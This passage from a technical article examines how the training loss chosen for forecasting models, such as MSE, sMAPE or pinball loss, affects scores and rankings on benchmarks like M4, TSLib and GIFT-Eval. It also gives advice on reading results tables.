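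Suppose sales over the next two months will be either 90 and 110 or 50 and 250, with equal probability. The mean forecast is 70 and 180. If the training loss divides squared error by the variance of the actual sales in those two months, the second outcome gets a hundredth of the weight of the first, because its variance is 100 times as large. The optimal forecast is then about 90 and 111, and a planner who used it would almost ignore the chance of selling 250. The difference between the two forecasts shrinks over longer forecast periods if the variance becomes more predictable. Dividing by the variance of past sales avoids the problem.

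## Published comparisons in which the training loss and the reported metric differ

One model can score better than another because its network is better or because its training loss is closer to the reported metric. To tell which, readers need to know the training loss of every model compared, which many papers omit. The M4 competition is a good place to start because its leading entrants described their losses in detail.

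### What the leading M4 entries minimised

M4 ran from January to May 2018 and offered €27,000 in prizes, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. Entrants forecast 100,000 series: 23,000 yearly, 24,000 quarterly, 48,000 monthly, and 5,000 weekly, daily or hourly. Every value is positive, so sMAPE's problems with zeros don't arise. The organisers ranked point forecasts by OWA:

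OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / benchmark's sMAPE + MASE / benchmark's MASE)

The benchmark is a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, so its OWA is exactly 1. For most series, forecasts at or near the median score best on both components of OWA, so squared error was a poorly matched training loss.

Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won the M4 competition. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes his model, which trains a neural network jointly with a classical smoothing model. The smoothing model estimates each series' level and seasonal pattern, and the network forecasts the logarithm of what remains after these are divided out. According to *M4 Forecasting Competition* (Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua, 2018), Smyl began with plain absolute error as the loss because sMAPE and MASE are both absolute errors with different scalings, and the data were already scaled.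 In tests on past data, the forecasts were too high on average, so he switched to the pinball loss with a weight slightly below one half, typically 0.45 to 0.49, which targets a percentile just under the median.

The correction is small. If the logarithm of an outcome has a standard deviation of 0.14, which gives an sMAPE of about 11%, the 48th percentile is 0.7% below the median and the 45th is 1.7% below. Smyl suspects that the logarithms caused the upward bias, but they can't be the whole explanation, because minimizing absolute error on logarithms still gives the median. Averaging many models' forecasts after converting them back from logarithms, as he did, raises the result a little, and an imperfect network can be biased for other reasons.

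The runner-up, FFORMA, was trained with a loss based on the competition's score. Nine standard methods each forecast every series, and a model made of decision trees assigns the methods weights based on 42 features of the series, such as the strength of its trend (Montero-Manso, 2018, *Methodology*). The trees learn from a held-out part of each series, where the OWA error of each method is known. Their loss is the weighted average of those nine errors.

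This loss is different from the OWA of the combined forecast. Suppose the outcome is 100 and two methods forecast 80 and 120. With equal weights the combined forecast is right, but the loss still uses the methods' average error of 20. The loss is lowest when all the weight goes to the method with the lowest expected error, so in theory it favours picking one method over combining several. Montero-Manso presents the restriction as a kind of regularisation that reduces overfitting. The abstract of *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) gives the goal as minimising the loss "obtained from a weighted forecast combination", which could easily be read as the loss of the combined forecast. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) gives the same formula as the methodology page.

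This entry uses the OWA loss only to set the weights of the nine methods. The R functions for those methods fit most of them by maximum likelihood or least squares, so even this entry mixes several losses.

The winner's lead over FFORMA came mainly from its sMAPE, which was 3% lower (11.374 against 11.720). On MASE, *FFORMPP* (2019) reports 1.53 for the winner and 1.54 for each of the next two entries. *A combination-based forecasting method for the M4-competition* describes an entry that finished fourth on OWA but second on sMAPE, ahead of FFORMA.

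The two halves of OWA, sMAPE and MASE, also weight the series differently. Yearly series make up 23% of the data. They contribute about 27% of the winner's sMAPE but 45% of its MASE, because MASE divides the errors of forecasts up to six years ahead by the average change over a single year. An entrant who improved only the yearly forecasts would therefore gain more through MASE than through sMAPE.

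### How much of the N-BEATS result comes from the network

N-BEATS, which appeared the year after the M4 contest, reached an sMAPE of 11.135 and an OWA of 0.795, compared with the winner's 11.374 and 0.821. These scores, its best, come from pooling two versions. Each version takes the median of 180 models, trained on sMAPE, MASE and MAPE with six input lengths and several random initializations. The pooled sMAPE is 2.1% lower than the winner's and the OWA 3.2% lower, which implies that the MASE is about 4% lower.

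*N-BEATS* attributes its results to the network, and some of its experiments support this. They change the connections between the network's blocks and keep the rest of the training set-up the same, with 18 models per version. The standard generic version has an OWA of 0.803. Feeding every block the same input raises it to 0.822, about the M4 winner's score, and removing all the shortcut connections raises it to 1.030, worse than the benchmark. The number of models matters much less. Using 18 instead of 180 worsens the result by less than 0.5%.

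The N-BEATS paper doesn't report separate scores for each training loss, so a reader can't tell how the model would have done on M4 with sMAPE alone, or with MSE. According to Appendix D, mixing models trained on several metrics helped on the validation data for M3 and M4, while training on MAPE alone worked best for a set of tourism series scored by MAPE.

When the score favours the median, a rival model that forecasts the mean of a lognormal outcome will have a higher expected sMAPE. If the outcome's logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.14, the increase is roughly 0.03 points, about an eighth of the 0.24-point gap between N-BEATS and the M4 winner. If the standard deviation is 0.8, the increase is roughly 3.9 points, so the whole gap could arise if 6% of series were that uncertain.

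Smyl's entry, however, wasn't trained on squared error. Its loss targeted a value close to the median, as the N-BEATS losses do on easy series. The difference in loss is therefore unlikely to explain the entire gap, although a loss can also change accuracy by making training easier or harder. The comparison with M4's best pure machine-learning entry, which scored 12.894, is weaker evidence for the network unless that entry was trained with a comparable loss.

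To separate the effect of the loss from that of the network, a study would train both networks on both losses and report all four results. Published tables usually report only the old network with its old loss and the new network with its new one. N-BEATS also had an advantage because it came out after the test values were public, though its developers tuned it on separate validation data. It does worse than the winner on the 10,975 monthly microeconomic series, where its sMAPE is 0.34 points higher.

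### Long-horizon benchmarks and the M4 task in TSLib

Much recent work on neural forecasting instead tests models 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps ahead on a handful of datasets, such as electricity use and road traffic, and reports MSE and MAE. The usual training loss is MSE. *Zeus* (2026) uses those four lengths, and *Kairos* (2025) gives MSE and MAE as its metrics for the version in TSLib, the Time-Series-Library.

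The usual pipeline standardises each variable with the mean and standard deviation of its training period, then computes the scores on the standardised values. A model that always forecasts the training mean therefore has an MSE of about 1, as long as the test period resembles the training period. An MSE of 0.4 means that the model explains about 60% of the variance. The score doesn't give the error in original units such as kilowatts or cars, and a variable that hardly matters in practice counts as much as the largest one.

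A model trained on MSE learns to forecast the mean, which minimises expected MSE, but the median minimises expected MAE. For the lognormal demand used earlier, forecasting the median gives a 7% lower MAE, while forecasting the mean gives an 8% lower MSE. Two models that estimate the same distribution can therefore each have the lower error on one metric, by a margin that would look like progress in a paper.

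TSLib treats M4 as a separate short-term task. Its long-horizon code trains on MSE, while its M4 scripts select sMAPE as the loss, and the program reports sMAPE, MASE and OWA. A paper that uses the library for both tasks trains the same architecture on two losses, often without comment. Its M4 scores may look strong next to those of a model trained on MSE, and weak next to the published N-BEATS score, which comes from a large ensemble. Authors can change the loss, so the quickest way to check which one a paper used is to look at the setting in its script.

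### What foundation models learn to predict

*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wan, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) surveys nineteen such models and finds a stated forecasting loss for fifteen, none of which trains on sMAPE.

| Training loss | Models | What a perfect fit would give |
|---|---|---|
| Like squared error | TimesFM, TTM, Timer, Time-MoE | The mean |
| Pinball loss at several percentiles | Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TiRex, Kairos, YingLong, FlowState | The median and other percentiles |
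| Likelihood | Moirai, Lag-Llama, Toto | The whole distribution |
| Cross-entropy over ranges of values | Chronos | The whole distribution |
| Flow matching, which turns random noise into possible futures | Sundial | The whole distribution, through random draws |

Of the other four, MOMENT and TSPulse learn to fill in hidden parts of a series, TabPFN-TS reuses a network built for tables, and TimeGPT's developers don't say which loss they used.

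The last column needs some care because YingLong's loss has the outcome in its divisor, which pulls its forecasts below the true median. The survey also relies on each model's source paper, and a later version of a model can use a different loss. For example, its entry for TimesFM cites the original 2024 paper, so comparing TimesFM-3 with another model requires looking up that version's loss.

Wan and colleagues forecast hourly returns for 1,000 US shares. An investor mostly wants to know which shares will do better than others, so the natural metric is the correlation between forecast and actual returns across the shares in each hour. Models trained on MSE gave almost flat forecasts and ranked the shares poorly. Training directly on the correlation improved the ranking, but the forecasts varied more than 20 times as much as the actual returns.

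Some of the flatness is correct under squared error. If only 1% of the variance in returns is predictable, the best possible correlation is 0.1, and the forecasts with the lowest MSE have a tenth of the standard deviation of the returns. The poor ranking of the shares is a separate fault, because scaling all the forecasts down by the same factor doesn't change their order. Adding a correlation term to the MSE loss nearly tripled the correlation on this dataset and kept the size of the forecasts close to that of the returns.

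### How GIFT-Eval scores a point forecast

*t0* (2026), a paper on a new foundation model, calls GIFT-Eval the standard benchmark for pre-trained forecasters. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks from 23 datasets and reports MASE, computed from each model's median forecast, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome. According to *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026), the benchmark approximates CRPS by averaging pinball losses over a set of percentiles.

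The median minimizes expected MASE, so a model that produces only a mean is at a disadvantage on skewed data. For the lognormal demand, the penalty is 8%. A 5% difference in MASE separates the two versions of *t0* by nine places. The first, at 0.724, would rank 12th, while the second, at 0.687, ranks third behind TimesFM-3.0 and Granite-PatchTST-FM. Few of the benchmark's series are likely to be as skewed as the lognormal example, but even a smaller penalty could lower a model's rank by several places.

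CRPS penalizes models that output a single number even more. If the outcome is normally distributed and the score uses percentiles from the 10th to the 90th in steps of ten, submitting the true median at every percentile scores 29% worse than submitting the true percentiles. In five groups of tasks in *GIFT-Eval* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, N-BEATS has a CRPS 21% to 50% higher than PatchTST, a transformer. If the benchmark ran N-BEATS in its original form, which forecasts one number per date, much of that gap could come from the output format.

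The GIFT-Eval leaderboard divides each score by that of the seasonal naive forecast on the same task, then takes the geometric mean over tasks, as *Kairos* describes. With a geometric mean, the choice of baseline can't change the ranking. Suppose model P has relative scores of 0.5 and 1.0 on two tasks, and model Q has 0.7 and 0.8. Their geometric means are 0.71 and 0.75, so P leads by about 5%, while their ordinary averages tie at 0.75. If the naive forecast had been twice as accurate on the first task, both models' relative scores there would double. The geometric means would become 1.00 and 1.06, leaving P's lead unchanged, but the ordinary averages would become 1.0 and 1.1, breaking the tie in P's favor. The choice of baseline can therefore change a ranking by OWA, which uses an ordinary average.

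Newer papers often report M4 results this way too. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) scores its forecasts on the M1, M3, M4 and tourism series by MASE and a scaled CRPS, so its results can't be compared with N-BEATS's sMAPE of 11.135 or OWA of 0.795.

### One name for several formulas

Two papers' sMAPE values may not be comparable. The dispute over the formula between 1985 and 2004 left several versions in use, and authors still add their own changes.

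*Think Globally, Act Locally* (Sen, Yu and Dhillon, 2019), which introduces the DeepGLO network, divides by |y + f|, the absolute value of the sum, and leaves out every term in which the outcome is zero. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) keeps the denominator from falling below 0.6, as Suilin did. The table applies each formula to the same pairs, assuming that the 2026 paper also multiplies by 200%.

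| Outcome | Forecast | Standard sMAPE | DeepGLO formula | Floored formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 110 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |
| 0 | 10 | 200% | Left out | 198% |
| 0 | 0 | Undefined | Left out | 0% |
| 10 | −5 | 200% | 600% | 199% |

Leaving out the zeros has the largest effect. For the product that sells 10 units on some days and nothing on the others, a constant forecast of 10 has zero error under the DeepGLO formula, however rare the sales are. With sales on 40% of days, the same forecast has a standard sMAPE of 120%.

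The scale of the demand study's scores is also uncertain. Its basic formula divides the error by half the sum of forecast and outcome. The study then replaces "the denominator" with the floored version, which omits the half. Read literally, this makes every score half as large as the table above shows. The sMAPE of 37.03 that the study reports for its proposed method on grocery sales could therefore be on a scale with a maximum of either 200% or 100%.

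The definition of MASE also varies. The usual scale is the naive forecast's average error on the history, but the formula printed in *N-BEATS* also includes the forecast period, and the one in the demand study appears to use the forecast period alone. Because both scales use actual values from the forecast period, the score depends on how much the series moved during that period.

These two studies also contain rankings that depend on the metric. Sen and colleagues trained on squared error and on the total absolute error divided by total sales, known as WAPE. On electricity data in original units:

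| Model | WAPE | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGLO | 0.082 | 0.341 | 0.121 |
| Its local network alone | 0.092 | 0.237 | 0.126 |

DeepGLO has a lower WAPE and sMAPE than the simpler local network, but the local network's MAPE is 30% lower. WAPE gives most weight to the largest customers and MAPE to the hours with the lowest use, so the local network was probably more accurate at low values.

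The demand study trains an agent to choose among six forecasting networks and rewards it for a low MSE, but compares the methods by sMAPE and MASE. On a set of grocery sales, an earlier type of agent has a better sMAPE (37.59 against 37.77) but a worse MASE (1.89 against 1.83) than stacking, a standard way of combining models. This difference in ranking may be due to chance. The standard deviation of sMAPE is about 10 points, and if that measures variation over the ten training runs, the averages are uncertain by about 3 points.

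### Two models that swap places

The training loss alone can reverse a ranking of models. For example, a shop sold 40, 50, 50, 60 and 200 units in five weeks with identical model inputs. Model A, trained on MSE, learns to forecast the mean, 80. Model B, trained on sMAPE, learns to forecast 50, which has the lowest average sMAPE on those weeks. Over the next four weeks with the same inputs, the shop sells 45, 55, 60 and 190 units.

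| Sales | Squared error, A (80) | Squared error, B (50) | sMAPE term, A | sMAPE term, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1,225 | 25 | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| 55 | 625 | 25 | 37.0% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 400 | 100 | 28.6% | 18.2% |
| 190 | 12,100 | 19,600 | 81.5% | 116.7% |
| **Average** | **3,588** | **4,938** | **50.8%** | **38.7%** |

A paper introducing model B could correctly report a 24% lower sMAPE than model A, and a paper introducing model A could correctly report a 27% lower MSE than model B. Neither result would show that one network is better than the other, because both models learned all there was to learn from the data. Retraining A on sMAPE would make it forecast 50, as B does, and the difference would disappear.

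The shop sold 350 units. A's forecasts total 320 and B's total 200, so A is more useful for ordering the month's stock, despite its worse sMAPE.

### Reading a results table

A reader first needs to know the training loss of every model, including the baselines. Baseline scores copied from earlier papers come from models trained with the losses used in those papers. If only the new model was trained on the metric used for scoring, as in the comparisons that Hewamalage and colleagues criticise, the table can't show that the new architecture is better.

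It also helps to know which number each model submitted, since a model that predicts a distribution can supply a different one for each column. Some further details are often in an appendix or in the code:

- **Units:** whether the authors computed the scores on original or standardised values. An MSE of 0.4 on standardised data can't be compared with one in units.
- **Formula:** the denominator of sMAPE, its range, and what happens when the outcome is zero.
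- **Averaging:** whether each series counts equally, and whether the authors average the scores or their ratios to a baseline.
- **Ensembles and repeated runs:** how many models each score combines, and how much the score varies with the random starting point.

A table that reports both MSE and an absolute or percentage error is more informative than one that reports only one of them. When the new model has a lower sMAPE but a higher MSE than its rival, the first explanation to check is the training loss, which can be done quickly by comparing the sum of each model's forecasts with the actual total. When a model trained on sMAPE also has a lower MSE than a rival trained on MSE, the result is much stronger evidence for the network, because the model's training loss put it at a disadvantage on MSE.
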